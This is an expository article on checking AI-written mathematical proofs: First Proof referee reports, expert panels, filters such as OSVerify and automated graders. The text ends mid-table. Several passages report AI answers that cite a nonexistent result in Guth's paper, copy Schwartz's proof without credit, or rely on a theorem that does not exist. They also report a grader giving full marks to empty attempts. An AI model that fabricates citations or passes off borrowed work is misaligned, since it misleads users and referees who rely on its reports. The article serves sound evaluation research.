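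Press reports gave slightly different scores. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, placed UCLA second and OpenAI third, although the editors passed five answers from each. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited ProofCouncil with "six or seven", explaining that some answers were borderline and the threshold was unclear.

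The scores are now out of date. In October 2026, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly under a different scoring scheme, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

### What the referees caught

The reports are more informative than the totals. In what follows, 1A means System A's answer to Problem 1, and so on.

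The two referees of answer 1A disagreed on its grade. One found it essentially flawless apart from a misleading summary of the strategy, which the proof did not depend on. The other called it correct, with "essentially only expository concerns", and asked for minor revisions. The editors chose minor revisions. Yet the definition of "essentially flawless" allows purely stylistic objections, and the editors gave 6B that grade even though one of its referees found the argument quite difficult to check line by line. The organisers had given the referees a practical test for separating minor from major revisions, but none for separating minor revisions from "essentially flawless", which matters less because answers with either grade pass.

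In Problem 2, attribution was a bigger concern than exposition. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved an old conjecture that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band. For First Proof he posed a variant with a different class of maps, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. He thought that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, but that one who didn't might need years.

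Answers 2A and 2B both adapted Schwartz's proof without citing it. 2A followed his paper line by line in places, down to its terminology and the labels B, T, D and H. 2B used the same labels and cited two older works on Möbius bands, but not Schwartz's paper. The organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected 2A immediately if a human had submitted it. Both answers passed with minor revisions because their mathematics was correct. ChatGPT's answer, 2C, also passed with minor revisions. It cited the paper as background for its second half but did not acknowledge how closely its first half followed the paper. Momus's answer, 2D, used Schwartz's theorem directly but applied it to maps the theorem does not cover, and failed.

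By the organisers' count, referees found citation problems in at least 11 of the 17 passing answers. A reader who saw only the grades would have missed these problems.

Problem 4 is to prove that a certain kind of map between four-dimensional boxes can exist only if the first box is large enough compared with the second. In answer 4C, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially equivalent to this and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. That paper contains no such result, as all three referees noticed. ChatGPT's deduction from the theorem was trivial but valid, so a grader who trusted the citation and checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

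The error in 5C was harder to see. Problem 5 concerns a heat equation with random noise and a force that acts only where the solution is zero. It asks whether the equation can have more than one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over its states that does not change with time. It cannot, and one way to prove this starts with an invariant measure μ. If there were others, one of them, ν, would be concentrated on a set A to which μ gives probability zero. Now suppose that, from every starting state, the solution at some later time has probability zero of being in any set to which μ gives probability zero. Then a system that starts distributed according to ν must leave A, which contradicts the invariance of ν.

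This argument needs the property to hold from every starting state. The result that ChatGPT cited gives it only from almost every state, which allows exceptions that have probability zero under μ. But ν could be concentrated entirely on those exceptions, so the proof fails at the step described as key in the answer. The referees unanimously rejected the answer, and the organisers commented that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error.

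Answer 5A, from ProofCouncil, proved a property of this kind instead of citing it. It controlled the irregular force with the stochastic sewing lemma, a recent tool, then showed that the force changes the equation's behaviour too little to allow a second invariant measure. The human authors had spent four or five weeks on their proof, which also needed sewing estimates but used them differently and established a weaker intermediate result. All three referees rated 5A essentially flawless. A grader looking for the steps of the human proof could easily have marked 5A down, and a grader impressed by fluent use of the right concepts could have passed 5C.

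### How far to trust the verdicts

Asking authors to nominate referees clearly produced the right expertise. The referees noticed when answers failed to credit particular papers in computability theory, and they knew what Guth's paper did not contain. But authors may nominate people who think as they do and share their blind spots. There is little sign that this made the referees hostile to unfamiliar arguments, since they passed 5A and three answers to Problem 9 that all differed from the human solution. An error that the whole circle tends to overlook would be harder to detect, because nobody outside it read the answers.

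Schwartz himself seems to have refereed the answers to Problem 2. The organisers write that one reviewer's identity can be deduced from a remark about 2B, that it is "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. He was probably the best-qualified person to recognise the borrowing, but it had also wronged him, a conflict of interest that would normally worry journal editors. The rule about correct answers limited the possible damage, since a referee could not fail a sound proof for not citing him. He could still have been harsher about an unclear step, and each member of a panel of two or three has a lot of influence.

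The verdicts were also not fully independent, despite the blinding. The same referees read several answers to one problem, and one review of 1B refers to a review of a similar answer. Reading several answers helps referees compare systems, but the earlier answers may affect how they judge the later ones. Referees of the same problem spent two days at one meeting, and those on 8A debated the grade. Animal names hid which system had written each answer, but the referees knew that all the answers were written by AI.

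None of the editors' 39 summaries describes one referee passing an answer that another failed. This is encouraging, though the discussions may have contributed to the agreement. The referees probably agreed less often on the exact grade. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the reports into a test for automated graders in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They left out one system's error-ridden answers and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 proofs, only three of them correct. Disagreements like the one over 1A may explain why so few of the 17 passing answers were kept.

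Two days is a short time for this work, since some correct answers were, according to Moskowitz, so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them. Haste undermines passes more than failures, because a referee who accepts a proof can only report finding no errors, rather than point to a specific step as grounds for the verdict. In February, OpenAI's answer to Problem 2 looked correct for days before the company's own developers gave up on it.

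The grading took a lot of expert time. Thirty referees worked for two days, or about a day and a half per verdict. That excludes travel, the editors' time and the work of writing the problems. With two or three reports on each answer, a report took between half and three-quarters of a day on average, whereas graders of QEDBench's university-level proofs needed about 45 minutes per proof. Producing the answers often cost much less than grading them. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by the system's developers, reports model costs of about $350 per problem for their system and $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped pay for the grading, including modest research funding for each referee. The organisers accepted the money with no conditions attached and spent none of it on the editors.

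Ten problems are too few to rank systems that perform at a similar level. If ProofCouncil's problems were a random sample from a larger pool, six passes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. On the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil passed everything that ChatGPT passed, plus Problems 3 and 5. When two equally good systems differ on two problems, the same system passes both half the time. The organisers also kept only problems that other commercial models had failed in the preliminary tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how often these systems would solve whatever a mathematician happened to ask.

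Problem 3 raises a different difficulty because its authors had only a partial answer. It asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. They proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. Answer 3A, which passed, did not prove their result but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family, p = 2/k with k at least 6. Answer 3D, which failed, proved only the case p = 1/k, by a known argument that it did not credit, and added a false conjecture. Both decisions look reasonable, but the four-grade scale does not specify how much of an open-ended question an answer must settle.

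### A second panel, and a rule of unanimity

A separate group of experts has graded answers from both rounds, which gives a rare check on the official verdicts. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recruited ten mathematicians, paid by the hour, to assess their own system, RMA, alongside its competitors. At least three experts independently judged the answers to each problem, without knowing which system had written each answer.

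For the February problems, each expert called an answer correct, incorrect or inconclusive. The panel's verdict was "correct" only if every expert said so and "incorrect" only if every expert said that. Everything else became inconclusive:

| System | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (six answers) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 3 | 4 | 3 |

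For Aletheia, this matches the count from Feng and colleagues' own experts, who were unanimous about five answers and split on one. OpenAI, which had thought at least five of its answers were probably correct, did worse.

Requiring unanimity makes a verdict of "correct" very unlikely to be wrong, but it leaves many answers undecided. Suppose again that three experts each judge a proof correctly 85% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that they can only accept or reject. All three accept a valid proof with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, and all three reject it about 0.3% of the time. The remaining 38% of valid proofs are inconclusive, whereas a majority vote would accept 94% of valid proofs. The unanimous panel accepts only about 0.3% of invalid proofs, against 6% under a majority vote. Unanimity also becomes less likely as more experts are consulted. With seven experts,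 a valid proof would win unanimous approval only 32% of the time, so Aletheia's team made a unanimous verdict less likely each time it consulted another expert.

First Proof's editors, by contrast, gave every answer a verdict in June, even where the referees differed, and published the reports so that others could see the disagreement. That suits a benchmark, which needs a score for each answer. A mathematician deciding whether to build on a proof may find the label "inconclusive" more useful than a close decision either way, although it doesn't show whether the experts contradicted one another or all had the same doubt.

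For the June problems, Zhao and colleagues dropped the three labels and asked their experts for a pass or a fail, where a pass meant flawless or needing only minor revisions. That is nominally the official pass line, but the scores came out differently:

| System | Passes from First Proof's editors | Passes from the RMA panel |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 3 |
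| Princeton Momus | 1 | 1 |

Zhao and colleagues list the same running costs for these systems as the official report, which suggests that their panel read the same answers. If so, the two sets of verdicts must differ on at least five of the 39, and the size of ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT depends heavily on who did the grading. ProofCouncil led by one problem according to the editors and by four according to the panel. The same panel passed eight of RMA's answers. Blinding protects against open favouritism, but the developers of a competing system chose the graders and wrote their instructions.

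Those instructions may account for part of the gap. They give a localised clarification or a corrected citation as examples of a minor revision, and they don't include First Proof's question about trusting a repair without seeing it. They also lack First Proof's guarantee that a correct and comprehensible proof passes despite any faults in its presentation, so an expert could have failed a proof like 2B for copying its central argument.

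## Filtering AI answers before experts read them

First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 answers. Models can attempt hundreds of open problems at a time, so an obvious way to save expert time is to have a model discard the bad answers first.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Google DeepMind tried this on Paul Erdős's problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the team ran Aletheia, the system that later attempted First Proof's February problems, on 700 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. The candidates fell away in three stages:

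| Stage | Who or what checked | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems | – | 700 |
| Automated check | Aletheia, reasoning in ordinary language | 212 |
| First human reading | Mathematicians on the team | 27 |
| Close examination | Specialists, who consulted outside experts where necessary | 13 |

Of the answers that passed the automated check, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the intended question. The first human reading must therefore have removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

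Aletheia correctly answered Problem 75 as listed, but the listed question was not the intended one. The listed question was whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (the smallest uncountable number) if no line may join two points of the same colour, even though every large finite piece of the graph contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia deduced from a theorem published in 2020 that such a graph exists. Outside experts then told the team that the intended question also required the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed the missing condition, because the mistake was in the question, which Bloom's website had copied accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

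Five of the 13 solutions seemed to be original, and the other eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. A revision of the paper, posted a week later, moved Problem 935 out of the five. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had remained "open" because they were obscure rather than hard.

The mathematicians considered about 16 answers for each one that answered the intended question. Even an automated check that judged correctness perfectly would have left 63 answers, or about five for each useful one. The team graded only answers that had passed the automated check, so the study does not show how many valid answers the check rejected on the other 488 problems.

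### Proposing errors and confirming them

OSVerify, a system from Stanford University, limits the loss of valid answers. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measure a filter by its false-rejection rate (FNR), the share of valid answers it discards, and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of invalid answers it discards. They cap the FNR, for example at 5%, and then try to make the TNR as high as possible. Overall accuracy would be a poor target because valid answers to hard problems are rare. If 1% of answers are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 99% accurate.

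OSVerify divides the work between two roles, which the same model can fill:

1. The proposer looks for specific errors. It examines the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, and for each error it names the faulty step and explains why the error might invalidate the solution. It always has the full text available, because a step read in isolation can look unjustified when its justification is elsewhere.
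2. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial.

The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. A solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any one error receives, and the filter rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold. For instance, the proposer might object that the terse proof of √2's irrationality omits the reason squares have even exponents in their prime factorisations. The validator should agree that the reason is missing but call the gap minor. In the decimal answer, it should call the missing argument about the digits substantial.

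The design assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the model scored 0.68 at telling valid solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at telling substantial errors from other objections. The labels for which errors were substantial came from a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, so the 0.90 measures agreement with that model rather than with experts.

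### Results on three test sets

Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the model checking the solutions. Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. H2V (Hard2Verify) contains model-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to the twenty First Proof problems. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected with false rejections capped at 5%. In "voting", the model judges the whole solution 16 times, and the score is the share of rejections.

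| Test set | Invalid / valid solutions | One judgement | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 / 50 | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 163 / 37 | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 / 35 | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

A zero means that a single judgement rejected more valid solutions than the cap allowed, so the only permissible filter was one that passed everything. More votes did not close the gap between voting and OSVerify. Increasing the votes from 16 to 64 barely changed the TNR on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, presumably because a model that misses an error once tends to miss it again.

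The Putnam100 result is the least convincing. The valid solutions are all official ones from the competition's archive and the invalid ones were all written by language models, so a filter could do well partly by telling the two styles apart. The trained validator was also trained on other official Putnam solutions, and training helped far more on Putnam100 than on FirstProof-Eval. On H2V, where models wrote all the solutions, OSVerify beat voting by about 15 percentage points with gpt-oss-120b but by only 3 with another small model, gpt-5-mini.

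Nie and colleagues also found mistakes in H2V's expert labels. They relabelled five solutions as invalid, out of 42 that counted as valid under the experts' annotations, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist. Under the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to reject 12% of valid solutions, more than the 5% cap allowed.

### How many answers experts still have to read

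To see what a filter saves, suppose that N answers arrive and that a proportion p of them are valid. The filter passes Np(1 − FNR) valid answers and N(1 − p)(1 − TNR) invalid ones. If experts review everything that passes, the number of reviews per valid answer retained is

[Np(1 − FNR) + N(1 − p)(1 − TNR)] / [Np(1 − FNR)] = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid answer, and the fraction is the number of invalid answers experts review for each valid one.

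Take p = 0.1. With no filter, FNR and TNR are both zero, and experts need 1 + 0.9/0.1 = 10 reviews for each valid answer. With the FirstProof-Eval results and an FNR of 0.05, the filters give

voting: 1 + (0.9 × 0.641) / (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 7.1

OSVerify: 1 + (0.9 × 0.420) / (0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 5.0

The saving depends heavily on how rare valid answers are:

| Share of answers that are valid | No filter | Voting | OSVerify |
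|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 68 | 45 |

If 100 of 1,000 answers were valid, OSVerify would leave experts 473 to read, including 95 of the valid ones. That would roughly halve the number of reviews but might not halve the work, because the invalid answers that pass are likely to contain the subtlest errors.

A filter also doesn't help with answers that are correct but hard to use. Tao expects verified AI proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write them up readably, and a better filter would add to that backlog.

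The formula counts reviews per valid answer *retained*, so it leaves out the valid answers a filter discards. A filter can therefore improve its figure by becoming so strict that it discards many valid answers along with the invalid ones.

### The Ramanujan Challenge

Something like this happened in the Ramanujan Challenge, a competition that ran in July and August 2026. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes its ten problems, which concerned formulas for constants such as π and e. Anyone can check such formulas numerically, but proving them is much harder. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight of the problems, and the other two were open conjectures. They received 228 submissions, containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

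To cope with this, they built an evaluation pipeline with four steps:

1. Scripts run the submitted programs and build any Lean code. They record failures and look for commands such as "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a statement without proof.
2. One AI agent summarises the written proof and lists problems with it, and another does the same for the code. Neither sees the other's material, so the written proof cannot influence the reading of the code.
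3. A further agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts between them.
4. A human or a model uses all this to judge the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

The organisers tested the pipeline on 137 submissions to the eight solved problems. Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) judged each submission with and without it, under similar spending limits. The pooled results were:

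| | Written proofs, without pipeline | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdict | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wrongly called correct, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The pipeline clearly helped with code. Without it, the models agreed with the human verdicts no more often than a judge who called every piece of code "partial". For written proofs, it mainly made the models stricter. They called fewer flawed proofs correct, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%.

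The published counts imply that the models' TNR for written proofs rose from about 88% to 92%, if partial proofs count as invalid. At p = 0.1, the number of reviews per valid answer retained would fall from about 2.5 to 2.1. A filter that followed these verdicts would discard more than a third of correct proofs, even though the pipeline looks like an improvement by this measure and both versions look much better than OSVerify. To limit such losses, Nie and colleagues cap the false-rejection rate before they compare anything else.

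The human verdicts have weaknesses too. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission, and the evaluators used AI summaries from the pipeline as well as OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Larger models wrote those summaries, so the tested models did not see the same ones. The shared procedure may still have made humans and models more likely to reach the same verdicts.

### Errors in research papers

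A system that names specific errors can also help referee papers. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, this time with frontier models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area. It found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), by one of OSVerify's developers, lists the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and unit distances in the plane among the preprints' topics. The preprints may be part of OpenAI's large October release.

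The reports were useful because OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. But the main conclusions of all 11 papers still held after revision, so a filter that rejected papers for such mistakes would have kept all 11 results from expert readers. The developers also don't report how many false alarms experts had to dismiss.

Other cases suggest that the procedure can matter more than the model. Liu and two co-authors used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, which had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. According to Liu, checking a paper this way typically takes one to five hours. However, the developers chose to report these successes, so the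 cases do not show how often OSVerify misses errors.

OSVerify can also reject attempts while a solver is still working. Nie and colleagues paired it with an existing AI problem-solver on relative Langlands duality, a programme of conjectures that links several parts of number theory and geometry. Together the systems proved three open statements. Two are the flatness and commutativity of a certain algebra, and the third is a relation that Liu and a collaborator had established only under extra assumptions. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts confirmed them. The team did not report results for the solver with a simpler checker on these three statements, so OSVerify's contribution is hard to isolate.

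Models have become much better at finding errors in papers. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested them on 83 published papers with 91 known errors. The best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors that it reported were among the known ones. Gehrunger's search for counterexamples with GPT-6.1 Sol, published in October 2026, turned up much more than major errors, as the full breakdown on Proofs and Prompts shows:

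| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, with a central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model found at least one counterexample in 64% of the earlier papers, more than ten times the share with a major error. If a filter rejected every paper with a counterexample, most of the rejected papers would therefore be sound. OSVerify's validator is meant to prevent this.

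The rise in papers without a counterexample is also stronger evidence of change than the fall in major errors, because it involves far more papers. If Gehrunger is right that authors now run AI checks before posting, a second AI filter will have fewer errors to find, and human referees will increasingly face the errors that models miss.

### A threshold that rests on 35 valid solutions

The reliability of a cap on false rejections depends on the valid answers used to measure it. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% cap permits one false rejection (2.9%) but not two (5.7%). The scores of one or two solutions therefore determine the threshold. Even if the 35 were a random sample, one rejection would be compatible with an actual false-rejection rate of up to about 15%. The solutions are also less varied than a random sample, because several may solve the same problem.

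In their main results, Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for testing, which makes both voting and OSVerify look better than they are. In a separate test, they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming to be 90% confident of rejecting no more than 5% of valid solutions. Voting could not reject any solutions at that standard. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 valid ones. This is good evidence that OSVerify works better than voting, at least for competition problems with official solutions.

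Research problems rarely come with so many known answers. A filter that wrongly rejects 5% of all valid solutions would still pass every one of n known-valid solutions with probability 0.95ⁿ. To be 90% confident that the true false rejection rate is below 5%, this probability must be at most 0.10, which requires at least 45 known-valid solutions even if the filter passes all of them. With 35, the probability is 0.17, so FirstProof-Eval is too small to certify a 5% cap by this method, however good the filter is.

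### Which valid proofs get lost

An average false-rejection rate also does not show which valid answers a filter discards. Suppose 90 of 100 valid proofs use familiar methods and 10 are unusual. A filter that rejects one familiar proof and four unusual ones has a false-rejection rate of 5%, but it discards 40% of the unusual proofs, which may well be the ones mathematicians most want to see.

Comparing an answer with a reference proof can cause such losses. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with those in Thomas Heath's edition and reported 29 errors. Two of the paper's authors, who have mathematical training, confirmed 26 of them. The other three proofs were valid and proved exactly what the propositions stated, but the judge had marked a case as missing because Heath's proofs also treated cubes.

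OSVerify avoids this mistake because it judges answers without a reference proof. But all the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official, and up to 17 of the 35 in FirstProof-Eval are human-written, so a low false-rejection rate on these sets is weak evidence of how OSVerify would handle strange but valid AI proofs. Novel approaches do occur in practice. In the Ramanujan Challenge, an entrant with no higher mathematical education submitted a correct proof that was simpler than the organisers' own.

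Rechecking each suspected error helps only partly. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) goes through a proof step by step and, to avoid pedantic rejections, rechecks every step it has faulted. In a set of 21 proofs that experts had judged, it still failed to verify three valid proofs, at least 14% of the valid ones.

Experts could look for valid answers in a sample of the rejected ones, but this would take a lot of their time for each one found. In the example with 1,000 answers, OSVerify rejects 527, of which only five are valid. A random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. It would be more efficient to run the filter on proofs that experts already know are correct, including some that take unusual routes, and see which ones it rejects.

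### What counts as a substantial error

The validator's labels depend on a rule that Nie and colleagues wrote separately for each test set:

| Test set | When a gap is minor |
|---|---|
| Putnam100 | The argument is correct, and a competent reader can readily supply the missing detail |
| H2V | The missing detail is routine; omitting any nontrivial argument that the result needs is substantial |
| FirstProof-Eval | The solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nothing shows that the route fails |

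Under the FirstProof-Eval rule, a gap can be minor even if the missing lemma is difficult and a reader could not easily fill the gap. The same gap would be substantial under the H2V rule. Voting used these rules too, so the methods can be compared fairly within each test set. Results are harder to compare across test sets, because a lenient rule tends to lower both the false-rejection rate and the share of invalid solutions that the filter catches.

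The FirstProof-Eval rule is also more lenient than the test used by the June referees, who counted a revision as minor only if they would not need to see it. For example, the validator could easily pass ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which the editors rejected because a central claim was unproved. OSVerify may therefore have missed some invalid solutions because of this difference in standards rather than because it failed to notice the gap.

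A mathematician with a new kind of problem would have to write another rule, and the error rates measured under the existing three rules might not apply to it. The right rule also depends on what the answer is for. Someone looking for a promising idea may want the filter to pass a proof that is missing a hard lemma, whereas someone who intends to cite the theorem needs the filter to reject that proof.

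## Using a small set of expert grades to check automated graders

Experts can't read every answer a model produces, but they can read enough to measure how far to trust an automated grader. The experts and the grader mark the same sample of answers, and researchers compare the marks. If the marks agree well enough, the automated grader marks the remaining answers, of which there may be thousands. Researchers can then also use the expert marks to correct the automated grader's average.

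### Ninety proofs and three graders

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, trained five versions of a small model to write olympiad proofs. Each version made 1,440 attempts, for a total of about 7,200 proofs. Three other models graded the proofs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Nemotron. Each grader marked them from 0 to 7, using a rubric based on a human solution that took the same approach.

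The team checked the graders on 90 proofs that people had already graded, which appear to come from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve 90 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. The researchers expected grades on the full scale to be less consistent, so they had human evaluators use only four grades, which they converted to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

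The team measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 if the automated grades rise in a perfect straight line with the human grades and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them.

| Automated grader | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron, one draw | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, mean of five draws | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one draw | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one draw | 0.766 |
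| Mean of all three graders | 0.803 |

Averaging five draws, or runs of the grader on the same proof, helped Nemotron so much because its grades varied a lot between runs. If each grade is a stable score plus independent noise, the rise in correlation from 0.563 to 0.726 implies that noise made up about half the variance of a single grade. More draws would reduce the noise but not the errors in the stable score, so even an unlimited number would raise the correlation only to about 0.79. Adding different graders can also cancel some of those errors.

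A grader can correlate well with human grades and still be consistently too generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades averaged 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for the same proofs and rubrics, although the two correlated about equally well with the human grades. The older version gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at zero, and was more reluctant to give a 7. The human grades were closer to the newer version's. The 0.34-point difference is large here, because the team's main training method raised the average grade only from 0.97 to 1.15. Grading one model with Gemini 2.5 Pro and another with 3.1 Pro could have made that improvement look like a decline or almost three times as large, so the team used the same three graders throughout.

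Nemotron's worst fault, giving full marks to attempts that contained no mathematics, also went undetected in the validation because none of the 90 proofs was an attempt of this kind. Some of the small models' attempts only repeated the question for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave these 7 out of 7 on all five draws and described them as complete proofs. The team added a rule that used Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade alone whenever Nemotron's was the highest and the three graders' grades spanned at least four points. The rule changed 53 of the 7,199 grades. It lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs from 0.802 to 0.770, but the team kept it, which seems right because the rule's benefit could not show up in those proofs.

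### Larger collections of olympiad proofs

Most large sets of expert-graded AI proofs come from olympiads, which have official solutions and many former contestants who can grade. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges marked the proofs correct or incorrect over four weeks. All had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it.

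Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs with probability p and the errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%

Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, whereas professors in the university studies mostly disagreed about how serious a flaw was. Overlooked errors also make the 5% somewhat optimistic, because two judges who missed the same error counted as agreeing.

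GPT-5 agreed with the judges' verdicts on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, and on 90.8% when it took the majority of five runs. Two judges agreed with each other about as often. Since about 5% of the judges' verdicts are wrong, 89.3% agreement would mean that GPT-5 is about 94% accurate, provided that its errors are independent of the judges'. They may not be, because for much of the project the judges used lists of possible flaws that another model, o4-mini, had drawn up. Dekoninck and colleagues looked for signs that these lists had influenced the judges towards o4-mini's verdicts and found none.

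Three of the four models tested were worse at grading their own proofs than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3, for example, graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of the whole test set. A grader's accuracy on one model's answers therefore may not reliably predict its accuracy on another's.

IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad problems, each solution with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also describes an automated grader that runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. The paper calls this grader a reasonable proxy for experts but uses human grades for all its main results.

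*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that a later system, ProofGrader, reached expert-level agreement by giving a strong model both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Models did less well on a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a known amount. It measured agreement on the resulting 48 solutions by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in marks more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. No model that graded in the ordinary way reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and without them the best reached 0.53.

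ProofGrader's instructions produced very different results with different models. When each model graded every solution 16 times and the most common mark was taken as final, kappa was 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.27 for Kimi K2.5. A validation therefore applies only to the combination of model and instructions tested. Ospanov and colleagues proposed a method in which the model first argues for every mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rates how fair those arguments are. It raised Gemini's kappa to 0.63 but left DeepSeek's at 0.66. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

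The contrast with the Open Proof Corpus comes largely from the difference in tasks. Giving GPT-5 the official solution barely changed its accuracy on correct-or-incorrect verdicts (from 89.3% to 89.0%). Partial marks depend on how many points the examiners assigned to each step, which a grader cannot deduce from the proof alone.

### Cheap graders, by majority or unanimity

Grayzel asked whether the automated grader needs to be an expensive model. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grading all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time, since most of the proofs were wrong.

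Two hundred proofs were not enough to rank the best graders. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% across four runs, and on the full set of 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat it by 87.3% to 84.2%. The expensive models, which graded only the smaller sample, were still better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel's results also depend on every grader having received a reference solution.

Three cheap models together can pass a proof by majority vote or only when all three agree. The experts passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs, and the published rates imply these counts:

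| Rule | Proofs passed | Passed but failed by experts | Failed but passed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
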